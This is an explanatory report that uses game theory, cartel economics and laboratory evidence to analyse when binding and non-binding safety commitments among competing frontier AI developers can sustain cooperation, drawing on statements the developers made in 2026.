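# Non-binding and binding commitments among competing firms: how each sustains cooperation on safety

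## What problem are these commitments meant to solve?

Safety commitments among competing firms are promises or agreements by which rivals take on the cost of care, although each could gain on the others by skipping it. In mid-2026 the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, explained rather openly why they might need some. In June Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and that a pause by one company alone would change who the front-runner is but accomplish much less. OpenAI's position that month, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported it, was that no single lab or company should decide the pace. In July 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing each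 company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". (By the end of November Anthropic had in fact put off one training run by at least six weeks on its own, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.)

### Two firms, four outcomes

A small table can show the problem. Two firms, A and B, sell competing products. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to be careful (pay for safety) or careless (save that money and gain on its rival). The entries are hypothetical profits in arbitrary units, with A's listed first.

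| | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 10, 10 | 3, 13 |
| **A careless** | 13, 3 | 6, 6 |

If B is careful, A earns 10 by being careful and 13 by being careless. If B is careless, A earns 3 by being careful and 6 by being careless. A earns 3 more by being careless either way, so it does not have to guess what B will do. B is in the same position, so both firms are careless and earn 6 each, when they could have earned 10 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story of two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but who both serve longer sentences than if they had both kept quiet.

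The rest of this report relies on two differences in the table. Temptation is what a firm gains at once by being careless while its rival is careful (13 − 10 = 3). Exposure is what a firm loses by being careful while its rival is careless (6 − 3 = 3). The two happen to be equal here, but a remedy for one may not affect the other. Temptation gives a firm a reason to cheat a rival it trusts, while exposure gives it a reason to cut corners before a rival it distrusts does.

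Suppose the other numbers stay the same but a lone careless firm earns only 8, perhaps because buyers who can get a safe product from its rival will not pay much for an unsafe one.

| | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 10, 10 | 3, 8 |
| **A careless** | 8, 3 | 6, 6 |

A firm is no longer tempted to be careless when its rival is careful, since care now earns it 10 and carelessness 8. But a firm that is careful while its rival is careless still earns only 3, so A's best choice depends on the probability, p, that it assigns to B being careful. On average, care earns A 10p + 3(1 − p), which is 3 + 7p, and carelessness earns 8p + 6(1 − p), which is 6 + 2p. The two are equal at p = 0.6, and above that care earns more. Economists call this game a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The game has two stable outcomes,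 one where both firms are careful and one where both are careless. Even if both firms prefer the first outcome, they can get stuck in the second if each thinks the other has, say, a one-half chance of being careful.

The same calculation for the first table gives 3 + 7p for care and 6 + 7p for carelessness. Carelessness is better by 3 at every value of p, so even if A were certain that B would be careful, A would still choose carelessness and get 13 rather than 10.

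It therefore matters a good deal which table is closer to frontier AI, and the developers' own statements support both. The news site Axios chose the first, the prisoner's dilemma, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But a company that would really slow down if its rivals verifiably did has stag-hunt preferences, because it would rather have the 10 than whatever it could earn by racing past competitors who had stopped. Anthropic claimed that preference for itself, yet in the same essay it called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead, which is the temptation in the first table. Both claims can be true if firms differ. Even so, a single rival with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs will be careless whatever the others do, and a stag-hunt firm that knows this will be careless too, since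 it then gets 6 instead of 3.

### Racing to the bottom

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, is the fullest early treatment of this problem for AI. It describes a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that it is in its own interest not to. This definition deliberately loosens an older one by the political theorist Jon Elster, under which each party must do better by not cooperating "regardless of what others do", so that each need only do better given what it expects others to do. The looser definition is more useful here because it covers both the game in the first table and the stag hunt when trust is below 0.6, and commitments can help in both. Elster's covers only the first.

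A firm racing to market can move faster by testing less. Suppose every firm would rather finish first than second. If one firm cuts its testing, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places worsen, which gives the rivals a reason to cut testing too. Once they all have, each firm is in roughly the position it would have held anyway, but every product is riskier. This is the race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues, who take the idea from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and others, point out that firms may keep cutting until winning is barely worth anything to the winner.

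Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race like this. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers' choices have raised minimum safety standards in older industries by making firms pay for their own failures. They expected these forces to be weaker in AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, regulators also struggle to measure the risk, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product.

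Their argument also assumes that moving first is an advantage, and they admit that it may not be. A latecomer can draw on the leader's research and watch how the market and the regulators react before spending money. If that is worth more than a head start, firms have much less reason to race. Askell and colleagues also expected the problem to be worse when the front-runners are close, because a small saving on safety can then decide who leads. Lotz quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has an interest in making a six-week delay look damaging, but if he is roughly right, the industry is close to the conditions in which they expected the problem to be worst.

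### Five factors, and what each one moves

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make a firm more willing to be careful, all of which appear in the first table.

- **High trust** is not a payoff at all. It is p, the probability a firm assigns to its rival's being careful.
- **Shared upside** is the pair of 10s in the top left cell. The higher they are, the better.
- **Low exposure** concerns the 3 that a lone careful firm earns. A higher figure makes care less dangerous.
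- **Low advantage** concerns the 13 that a lone careless firm earns. A lower figure leaves less to gain by cheating.
- **Shared downside** is the pair of 6s in the bottom right cell. Here worse is better: the less both firms earn from mutual carelessness, the more reason each has to avoid it.

A companion post, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), gives cases from other industries. Electronics makers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the European Union, so a firm that switched had little to lose if another refused (low exposure). A maker of USB connectors gains almost nothing by departing from the standard, because its plugs would not fit most devices (low advantage). After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, the American nuclear industry created and funded a private body to evaluate its plants, since a failure at one operator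 could damage public trust in all (shared downside). For trust, the post recommends that companies disclose what they spend on safety and commit publicly to a high standard. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the post, later co-wrote Anthropic's essay of June 2026, in which disclosure no longer seems to be enough and verification is the condition.

Of the five factors, only shared upside and low advantage can make mutual care stable in a single round. Mutual care is stable only if a careful firm facing a careful rival has no reason to switch, and on the original numbers it has one, because switching yields 13 and staying careful yields 10. If shared upside raises each 10 to 14, care has the higher expected payoff once p passes 0.75. If a lower advantage cuts the 13 to 8 instead, the game becomes the stag hunt, with its threshold of 0.6.

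Suppose only the shared downside grows, so that mutual carelessness earns each firm 2 instead of 6. A firm facing a careless rival now prefers care (3 against 2), but a firm facing a careful rival still prefers carelessness (13 against 10), so each hopes the other will take on the burden. Askell and colleagues note that games of this type are an exception, because more trust makes a firm *less* willing to cooperate. Warnings of disaster, however well founded, therefore need not make every firm careful. They do more once something else has removed the temptation to be careless. In the stag hunt, lowering the 6s to 4 reduces the trust each firm needs from 0.6 to one third, and so does raising the lone careful firm's 3 to 5.

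This account is simplified. Care comes in degrees, a firm can be careless without meaning to be, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has kept its word. Assuming a single round also often overstates the problem, because rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can respond to carelessness later. Askell and colleagues add a caveat that remains relevant: if AI progress is very rapid, the race may be closer to a single round.

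### Why safety differs from price

The first table also describes a cartel if "careful" means keeping the price high and "careless" means undercutting the rival. Each firm is again tempted to undercut, both end up with 6, and both would like an arrangement that keeps them at 10. The firms' incentives are the same, but the extra profit now comes from customers, who pay more for the same product. Askell and colleagues observe that a price war is a collective action problem that customers mostly benefit from. Antitrust law exists partly to keep firms from solving it.

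Safety is different because it also affects people who are not in the table. A car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians who had no say in the purchase, as well as its driver. Economists call harm to such third parties a negative externality, and where it is large, competition does not lead firms to the level of care that is best for society. If the firms would also prefer more care, an arrangement that moves them from 6 to 10 can benefit the public too. In OpenAI's formulation, developers cooperate by taking appropriate precautions, and they can still compete over everything else.

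Whether an arrangement helps customers has to be checked case by case. Safety rules can also protect the firms that helped to write them. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called the AI legislation that Amodei proposed in November 2026 "regulatory capture", with fixed costs that large labs can absorb but smaller developers cannot (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026, a reprint of an Axios article). A pacing agreement, in which frontier developers limit how fast they advance AI capabilities, is closer to a cartel than a shared testing standard is, because developers compete for customers partly on speed. Buyers would wait longer for better models, so such an agreement is justified only if the harm it avoids is larger than that loss.

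### Four kinds of commitment

The word "voluntary" tends to blur two distinctions. The first is between unilateral and reciprocal commitments. A firm makes a unilateral commitment whatever its rivals promise, and a reciprocal one in exchange for a rival's matching commitment. The second is between binding and non-binding commitments. A commitment is binding if an outside body, such as a court, regulator or arbitrator, can penalise a breach, and non-binding if none can. Unilateral and reciprocal commitments both exist in binding and non-binding forms.

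| | Non-binding | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** | Anthropic's 2026 promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access | A carmaker's written warranty, which a buyer can enforce in court |
| **Reciprocal** | Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's self-regulation programme | The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose programme a federal regulator can back with sanctions |

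Anthropic itself describes its promise as voluntary and unilateral, in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The two industry programmes are examples from Askell and colleagues, who report that observers generally consider the nuclear body more successful and suggest that the regulator behind it may be the reason.

In the running example, the two distinctions matter in different ways. If only A binds itself to be careful in the prisoner's dilemma, B does best by being careless, which earns B 13 and leaves A with 3. In the stag hunt, the same commitment is enough to make both firms careful, because B then knows that A will be careful and earns 10 by being careful too, but only 8 by being careless. If the firms meet only once, exchanging unenforceable promises doesn't change the prisoner's dilemma, since each firm still gains 3 by breaking its promise when the other keeps its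 own. A penalty of more than 3 for carelessness, applied to both firms, makes care the better choice for each, whatever the other does.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes conditional from unconditional commitments, and unilateral from multilateral ones. A conditional pledge is a promise to be careful only if named rivals are careful too. Anthropic's statement of June 2026 comes close to one, though it named no rivals. A firm that makes such a pledge never has to be careful alone, provided it can check what its rivals do before it acts, but the pledge also requires nothing of the firm until somebody else moves. Two firms that both make the promise and can check on each other have a way to reach 10 together, though if each waits for the other to go first, both can keep their word and still earn 6. The technology blog Tech Trenches, in *Same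 Song, New Ticker*, dismissed Anthropic's pledge as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will", which is too quick as a general verdict because it overlooks the case where both firms reach 10.

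## How can a promise that nobody enforces hold?

An unenforceable promise achieves nothing in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but most rivals deal with each other repeatedly. An agreement is self-enforcing if the parties keep it because they would lose more in later dealings by breaking it than they would gain now. Economists have mostly studied such agreements in price cartels, because an illegal cartel can't realistically sue a member for undercutting the agreed price. Their results need some adjustment to apply to safety.

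### The repeated game

Suppose A and B face the choice in the first table repeatedly, with no known last period. Both start out careful and stay careful as long as both have been, but after any breach they are careless forever. Game theorists call a rule like this a trigger strategy, and this version, in which the punishment never ends, the grim trigger.

Whether A keeps to the rule depends on how much it values later profit. The discount factor, δ, is the weight from 0 to 1 that a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. With a δ of 0.9, a profit of 10 is worth 9 now if it comes next period and 8.1 if it comes the period after that.

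If A stays careful, it earns 10 in every period:

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)

If A is careless now, it earns 13 once and 6 in every later period:

13 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 13 + 6δ / (1 − δ)

Care is at least as good when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 13(1 − δ) + 6δ, or 10 ≥ 13 − 7δ. So δ must be at least (13 − 10) / (13 − 6), which is 3/7 or about 0.43. The numerator is the temptation, and the denominator is the difference between what a lone careless firm earns and what it earns once its rival is careless too.

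If a period is a year, a δ of 0.43 corresponds to an interest rate of 133%. Hardly any business discounts the future that steeply, so with these numbers the promise holds easily.

The threat behind the promise is partly believable, because neither firm loses by carrying out the punishment. Once each expects the other to be careless, carelessness earns it 6 and care earns 3. But both would be better off forgiving the breach and going back to earning 10 each, and a firm that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep its word. Economists call this the renegotiation problem.

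The punishment can be short. One period of mutual carelessness deters a breach if the discount factor δ is at least 0.75, because the loss of 4δ then covers the gain of 3 from the breach. Two periods are enough if δ is 0.5. Keeping punishments short matters more for safety than for price. Firms that punish carelessness with carelessness endanger the bystanders the promise was supposed to protect, whereas customers gain when a cartel punishes a member by letting prices fall.

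A more general result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If firms are patient enough, repetition can sustain any pattern of behaviour that gives each of them more on average than it could guarantee itself alone. In the example, a firm can guarantee itself 6 by being careless. Mutual care, which gives each firm 10, can therefore be sustained, but so can an arrangement in which A is always careful and B only every other period, which gives A an average of 6.5 and B 11.5. Permanent carelessness also remains stable, because a firm whose rival is always careless does best by being careless too. Patient rivals can therefore keep a promise to be careful, but the theorem doesn't predict which of these outcomes they will reach.

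### What makes the promise harder to keep

The threshold of 0.43 applies only if B notices A's carelessness at once, and skimped testing can take longer to discover. If a breach stays hidden for three periods, A earns 13 in each of them before its profit drops to 6. The condition then becomes δ³ ≥ 3/7, which raises the threshold to about 0.75.

Now suppose B notices at once, but a lone careless firm earns 30 instead of 13, perhaps because it gains a lead its rival cannot quickly make up. The threshold is then (30 − 10) / (30 − 6), or about 0.83. If the payoff is 30 and the breach also stays hidden for three periods, even a firm with δ of 0.9 will cheat.

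| Lowest δ at which care holds | Lone careless firm earns 13 | Lone careless firm earns 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival notices at once** | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| **Breach hidden for three periods** | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The promise also fails if both firms know which period of the competition is the last. Nobody can punish a breach in that period, so both firms are careless then. Because they will be careless in the last period whatever happened earlier, a breach in the period before it also goes unpunished, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

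An uncertain end does less damage. Let q be the chance that the race ends after any given period. Firms earn next period's profit only if the race continues, so they weight it by δ(1 − q) instead of δ. For firms that otherwise discount at 0.9, care requires 0.9(1 − q) ≥ 3/7, which fails once q exceeds about 52%. With the prize of 30, care fails once q exceeds about 7%. If a period is a quarter of a year, a 7% chance per period means roughly a one-in-four chance that the race ends within the year.

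In AI these two changes would probably arrive together, because a developer that expects some future system to give its owner a lasting lead expects both a large prize and an end to the race. The developer will act on that expectation whether or not the lead would really last. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress makes the race resemble a single round, which is the limiting case, with q close to 1.

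The number of firms also matters, at least for prices. In the standard model, N identical firms share a monopoly profit M equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes all of M for one period, after which price competition drives everyone's profit to zero. Keeping the price up therefore pays if (M/N) / (1 − δ) ≥ M, which means the discount factor δ must be at least 1 − 1/N. That is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) derives a condition for N firms that reduces to this one when demand is constant. Cooperation on safety may be easier to sustain, because customers rarely all move overnight to the firm that tested least. But if being first wins most of the market, the cartel formula is a reasonable guide.

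### Punishing a rival that kept its word

The argument so far assumes that every breach is eventually discovered and that no careful firm is mistaken for a careless one. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members cannot see each other's output. They see only the market price, which falls when a member overproduces but also when demand is weak. They agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all produce at the ordinary competitive level for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again. A firm that overproduces gains at once but makes a return to competitive output more likely, and the agreement holds if the expected loss from that added risk is at least as large as the gain.

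In Green and Porter's equilibrium, no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this. When the price falls below the trigger, the firms understand that demand was weak, but they start a price war anyway, because if they let low prices pass, each would have a reason to overproduce next time.

In the running example, suppose δ is 0.9 and the firms cannot observe care itself, only alarms, such as an accident or a leaked memo. The chance of an alarm in each period is 10% when both firms are careful and 60% when one is careless. After an alarm, both are careless for a set number of periods. Two periods are slightly too few to deter a breach, but three are enough. With three, the firms spend about three periods in every thirteen punishing each other even though neither broke the promise, and each earns the equivalent of 9.2 per period instead of 10.

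With worse information, the promise quickly becomes more expensive to sustain. If carelessness raises the chance of an alarm only to 30%, the punishment has to last eleven periods and the equivalent profit falls to 8.5. If it raises the chance only to 20%, no punishment is long enough to make the promise hold. Firms in this position would do better to invest in finding out what their rivals are doing than to threaten them more harshly.

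The temptation to cheat can also vary from one period to the next. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms see how strong demand is before they set their prices. The gain from undercutting grows with today's demand, but the punishment comes later and so depends on average demand. Cheating is therefore most tempting in booms. In the running example with a δ of 0.5, a firm that cheats loses 4 in discounted profit under permanent reversion, which outweighs the temptation of 3. If a one-off boom raises all of this period's profits by half, the temptation rises to 4.5 and the promise no longer holds.

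In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms anticipate the temptation to undercut each other in a boom, so they lower the price just far enough that undercutting no longer pays. The cartel survives because it requires less restraint from its members. A safety agreement built the same way would relax its standards when carelessness is most profitable, such as in the months before an important launch, which is probably when outsiders would most want it to be strict.

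The evidence for the model is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner point to American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, where price wars broke out when demand was high. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* tested the model across industries and found that prices in high-margin industries moved more strongly against the business cycle, as the model predicts. But the largest price falls in concentrated industries provided little evidence of price wars in either booms or recessions.

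### What do the words of a pledge add?

Two rivals could follow the grim trigger without ever discussing it, and a pledge that nobody enforces does not change any of the numbers in the table. But the pledge may change what each firm expects of the other, and in the repeated game a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

Suppose A thinks that B either follows the grim trigger or is careless whatever happens. With a δ of 0.5, the total discounted profits to A are these:

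| | B follows the trigger | B always careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the trigger** | 20 | 9 |
| **A always careless** | 19 | 12 |

Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a game with two stable outcomes. A should start out careful only if it thinks B is at least 75% likely to follow the trigger. With a δ of 0.9, 8% is enough. Exposure plays no part in the 0.43 threshold, but it matters here because A loses 3 in the first period if it starts out careful and B does not. Firms that could sustain a promise may therefore never start cooperating, and talking might help them start.

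Game theorists call messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody cheap talk. One test of whether a rival should believe such a message is whether the sender would want to do what it said if the rival believed it. Cooper and Kühn (2014) note in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* that the game theorist Robert Aumann called this self-commitment in 1990 and also required a message to be self-signalling, meaning that the sender wants it believed only if it is true. He objected to cheap talk because a firm planning to be careless also wants its rival to be careful, so it will make the same pledge as an honest firm.

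In the one-round stag hunt from the previous section, the pledge "I will be careful" passes the first test because, if B believes it and is careful, A earns 10 by keeping its word and 8 by breaking it. The pledge fails the second test because A benefits from being believed even if it has decided to be careless, earning 8 if B believes the pledge and 6 if B does not. The pledge fails both tests in the original prisoner's dilemma.

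Aumann's test seems too strict for the stag hunt, where a firm is careless only because it fears that its rival will be. If it expects the rival to believe its pledge and be careful, it no longer has a reason to be careless, and the liar in Aumann's argument would get 8 instead of 10. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin pointed out in 1996, as Cooper and Kühn report, that the test leads to unlikely predictions about talk in stag hunts. In a game of collusion, no message can meet it.

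A pledge can pass Aumann's test if a careless firm would rather its rival were careless too. Suppose customers avoid a firm that is the only careless one, so that it earns 5 instead of 8. It would earn more, 6, if both firms were careless, so it has no reason to use a false pledge to persuade its rival to be careful. Customers who compare firms on safety therefore make carelessness less profitable and pledges more believable.

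### Threats and promises in the laboratory

Cooper and Kühn tested the effects of communication in an experiment with 346 students at Case Western Reserve University. Each student played up to 20 rounds of a two-period pricing game, with a new partner every round. In period 1, two sellers who both chose a high price earned 60 each, but a seller who undercut a high price with a medium one earned 114 and left the other with −24. Period 2 represented the future, in which any matching pair of prices was stable. Each seller earned 120 if both chose high, 90 if both chose medium and 30 if both chose low.

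Two sellers who kept to the high price throughout earned 180 each. A seller who cheated earned 204 after ending up at the medium price, but only 114 + 30 = 144 after ending up at the low price, so only the harshest punishment, the low price, could make cheating unprofitable.

Participants could not communicate in the first ten rounds, and by the tenth only 4% chose the high price in period 1. The experimenters then let different groups communicate in different ways.

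| What players could say from round 11 | High price in period 1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Almost disappeared |
| Propose period-1 prices from a menu | Rose at first, then almost disappeared |
| Propose prices from a menu for both periods, including after a breach | Rose at first, then fell to 12% by round 20 |
| Chat freely before period 1 | Rose, fell until round 17, then recovered to 72% by round 20 |
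| Chat freely before each period | High and steady throughout |

A statement of intent alone therefore produced a few rounds of cooperation. The third group's failure is more surprising, because its members could threaten to punish a breach and did so in 24% of pairs, compared with 18% in the group that chatted before period 1. But nine in ten of the third group's threats were to switch to the medium price, a punishment too mild to make cheating unprofitable. Every explicit threat in the chat group was to switch to the low price.

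In that chat group, receiving an explicit threat made a player about 26 percentage points less likely to cheat on an agreement, while receiving a promise of trustworthy behaviour had no detectable effect. Players who *sent* promises were about 19 points less likely to cheat, and those who sent threats about 40 points less likely. These last two figures show only an association, since a player may choose a message and a price together. The payoffs from cheating can explain much of this pattern, because players who had sent or received an explicit threat, or had sent a promise, lost about 28 units on average when they cheated, while the others gained about 24.

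These results suggest that a pledge to be careful does little to make a rival careful unless it also makes clear what will happen after a breach. They are also evidence against the strict form of Aumann's objection, because players responded to messages that could not pass his second test.

Cooperation was highest in the last group, where players could talk again after a breach. Theory predicts that this chance to talk will destroy cooperation because of the renegotiation problem: both players then prefer the high price in period 2 and will agree to it instead of punishing the breach. After one player had cheated, somebody did propose the high price in 89% of the conversations, and 64% of those pairs went on to choose it.

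Cooper and Kühn's explanation is that players who could talk could also rebuke each other for cheating. Of those whose partners had cheated them, 73% did. Of the 76 players, 56 never received a rebuke, and they cheated on 2% of their agreements. The other 20 cheated on 49% of theirs, and being rebuked did not make them cheat less. Cooper and Kühn call it an educated guess that the honest majority behaved well to avoid rebukes. They also doubt that the finding would carry over fully to companies, where people decide in groups and may care more about their colleagues' opinions than a competitor's. For frontier developers, the menu groups and the 20 frequent cheats may be the better comparison.

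### The sugar refiners' weekly meetings

Real cartels seldom leave transcripts, but the Sugar Institute, an American trade association, left records that come close. Fourteen firms with nearly all of the country's cane sugar refining capacity formed it in December 1927. The Institute met weekly, and Louis Placé, a vice president at one of the refiners, wrote over 500 pages of candid notes on the meetings between January 1929 and mid-1930. *Rules, Communication and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) uses these notes to examine how a cartel holds together in practice.

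The Institute set rules on how refiners could sell, but never set prices or market shares directly. Refiners had to announce their prices openly, could not offer quantity discounts or long-term contracts, and had to report every sale of damaged sugar. Without the last rule, a refiner could hide a price cut by selling good sugar to a favoured customer and calling it damaged on the invoice.

The rules targeted secret price cuts, where the detection lag was long. Public cuts were less of a danger because rivals matched them within minutes, before customers had bought much, so a firm had nothing to gain from them. The rules worked reasonably well. The margin between refined and raw sugar rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds compared with the previous three years, and the refiners' mark-up, measured as a share of price, more than doubled. But transparency also had a drawback for the refiners.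 When large buyers in Buffalo asked for delivery by barge, which suited them better, the Institute refused because barge rates made discounts too easy to hide. A safety agreement might similarly require all firms to use the same tests and reporting formats, even where a firm had a better method of its own.

Members cheated anyway, and the others responded much more mildly than the theory predicts. Members first raised accusations at a meeting. In March 1929 one refiner, American, accused another, Federal, of secretly cutting prices by loading barges for free, and the two argued over what "free on board" meant. Some accusations proved to be mistaken. A refiner caught in a single breach usually confessed or blamed its broker, and then stopped. If a breach was open or lasted longer, the others typically matched it, for example by making the same cut in freight rates. The South, where members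 were breaking many rules at once, was the only place where refiners threatened to suspend the whole code.

Genesove and Mullin contrast the refiners with the cartel in Green and Porter's model, which sometimes punishes innocent firms in order to deter all cheating. The refiners tolerated some cheating to avoid punishing the wrong firm. They could do this because they had invoices, investigators and weekly hearings, while the firms in Green and Porter's model observe only a price. Because the refiners met often, they could also have bargained their way out of punishments, but the notes contain no case of this.

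One cartel, seen through one executive's notes, is weak evidence, and the cartel operated under favorable conditions. Sugar-refining technology and demand for sugar barely changed in those years, so the rules did not have to keep up with a changing product, as rules on AI safety would. The Institute also could not control firms outside it. Foreign refined sugar rose from 0.5% of American consumption in 1926 to almost 15% in 1933, and Coca-Cola, the largest buyer in the country, switched entirely to foreign suppliers.

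## When does one firm's pledge bring its rivals along?

When the American sugar refiners restrained themselves, foreign refiners who had promised nothing took some of their market. A firm that pledges on its own to be careful runs a similar risk. Whether its pledge changes what rivals do depends on their best response, the choice that earns a rival the most once it believes the pledge.

Suppose A promises unconditionally to be careful and B is sure that A will keep its word. This makes B careful too in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma B stays careless and earns 13 instead of 6.

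### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two firms' choices strategic complements if more care by one makes care more attractive to the other, and strategic substitutes if it makes care less attractive. Being careful makes B worse off by the temptation if A is careful and by the exposure if A is careless, so A's care makes care more attractive to B only if the exposure is larger than the temptation.

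| | Temptation | Exposure | Care is a | B's best response if A is careful | B's best response if A is careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 3 | 3 | Neither | Careless | Careless |
| **Stag hunt** | −2 | 3 | Complement | Careful | Careless |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, but mutual carelessness earns 2** | 3 | −1 | Substitute | Careless | Careful |

In the bottom row, each firm wants the other to be the careful one, so if A pledges to be careful, B can be careless. A would do better to commit to being careless, because B would then be careful and A would earn 13.

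Even if care is a complement, a pledge may not be enough. If a lone careless firm earns 11, temptation is 1 and exposure is 3. A's care then makes care more attractive to B, but B still earns slightly more by being careless. The pledge does, however, reduce the penalty needed to make B careful from more than 3 to more than 1.

Safety measures can be complements or substitutes. Suppose an accident at either firm would ruin both, and that a careless firm has a 50% chance of an accident and a careful firm has a 10% chance. If A is careless, B's care lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 55%. If A is careful, B's care lowers it from 55% to 19%. Care is a complement here because B's spending on it reduces the risk more when A is also careful. Safety research that both firms can use is more likely to be a substitute, because B gains less by paying for further work when A has already found out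 more.

### When rivals do less

The best-known argument against going first concerns a public good, which benefits everyone regardless of who pays for it. In *Sequential Contributions to Public-Goods*, Varian (1994) compared two contributors deciding at the same time with a case where one can commit first.

Suppose firms A and B can both fund the shared research. Alone, A would spend 10 and B would spend 6. Both care only about the total, so B wants to spend one unit less for each unit A spends. If A pledges 4, B adds only 2, and the pledge produces no more research than the 6 B would have funded alone. If they decide simultaneously, A spends 10 and B spends nothing, because it wanted a total of only 6.

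If A commits first, it can announce that it will spend nothing, leaving B to spend 6. With logarithmic benefits, which Varian uses as an example, A prefers this to paying for everything itself unless it would spend at least 2.7 times as much as B if each were acting alone. Here the ratio is only 1.7, so the total falls from 10 to 6. If B commits first, it also announces zero, and A spends 10 as before. Varian shows that the total is never larger when contributors commit in turn than when they decide at the same time. He also shows that if they bid for the right to go first, the one that cares least about the good wins. Here B would bid up to about 9.1 and A only 4.9.

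In Varian's model, the harm comes from a firm that commits early to doing little, which is not what people usually mean by leadership. A generous pledge doesn't reduce total contributions, but it raises them only once the rival has stopped contributing.

People in the laboratory cooperate somewhat more than the model predicts. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues tested it in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009) and confirmed that total contributions were lower when one player went first. But some second players punished a stingy first player by giving less than would have earned them the most. First players therefore gave more than predicted, and going first brought no advantage. In *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010), players could choose when to contribute, and they avoided the harmful order, in which the person who values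 the good most commits early to a low contribution.

A unilateral pledge can also worsen the outcome of a later negotiation. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, considered a country that cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires, perhaps to set an example. Other countries respond by emitting more, so total emissions fall by less than the country's own cut at best. Total emissions can even rise, because the cut changes the agreement that the countries later reach.

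The running example shows why bargaining gets harder. Before anyone has pledged anything, failure to agree leaves A and B with 6 each, and an agreement to be careful gives both 10. If A has already bound itself to be careful, B gets 13 without an agreement and has no reason to accept 10. A would have to pay B for its care. The two firms together still earn 4 more if both are careful (20 instead of 16), and if they split that gain equally, A ends up with 5 and B with 15. A would have done better with mutual carelessness. (A country that has already cut its tariffs likewise has less to offer in trade talks.)

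Other effects can strengthen or offset this one. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, divide a country's best response to foreign emission cuts into free-riding, carbon leakage and an income effect. Leakage occurs when dirty production moves to countries with looser rules, much as impatient customers might move to a firm that skips its tests. The income effect arises because trade changes a country's income, and so how much it will pay for a cleaner environment. A country may respond to cuts abroad by cutting its own emissions too, depending on the relative strength of these three effects.

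### When rivals do more

In Varian's example, both firms know what the research is worth, and B learns from A's decision only how much is left to pay. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, instead considers a team in which one member knows how valuable the team's effort will be and the others don't. The others are free not to follow this leader, and they have good reason to doubt its claims, because it benefits from their effort whether or not that effort is worthwhile. Saying that the project is important therefore persuades nobody, but if the leader visibly works hard first, the others can infer that it believes what it says.

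In a safety example, suppose A knows whether a hazard is mild or severe, and B does not. If it is mild, the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma. If it is severe, two careful firms still earn 10 each and a lone careful firm 3, but a lone careless firm earns 8 and two careless firms earn only 2 each. B thinks there is a 30% chance that the hazard is severe. If A is careful, B expects to earn 11.5 by being careless (0.7 × 13 + 0.3 × 8) and 10 by being careful, so it is careless. B would be careful only if it thought the chance of a severe hazard was at least 60%.

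B cannot conclude from A's care alone that the hazard is severe. If it did, A would be careful even when the hazard was mild, to earn 10 instead of 6. To convince B, A has to do something more expensive, such as visibly delaying a product. When the hazard is mild, a delay costing more than 4 would leave A with less than 6, so A would not choose it. When the hazard is severe, A can earn only 3 if B remains unconvinced, so it would accept a delay costing up to 7. A delay costing 5 therefore convinces B to be careful too, because A would choose it only if it knew the hazard was severe.

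The example works only if A cannot stop taking care later. If A could delay, convince B and then quietly become careless, it would earn 13 when the hazard was mild. To rule this out, the delay would have to reduce A's payoff by more than 7, and no firm would accept a loss that large even when the hazard was severe.

The same reasoning, applied to pollution, can reverse Hoel's result. If a country's unilateral cut reveals that pollution does more damage than other countries thought, they may cut more as well.

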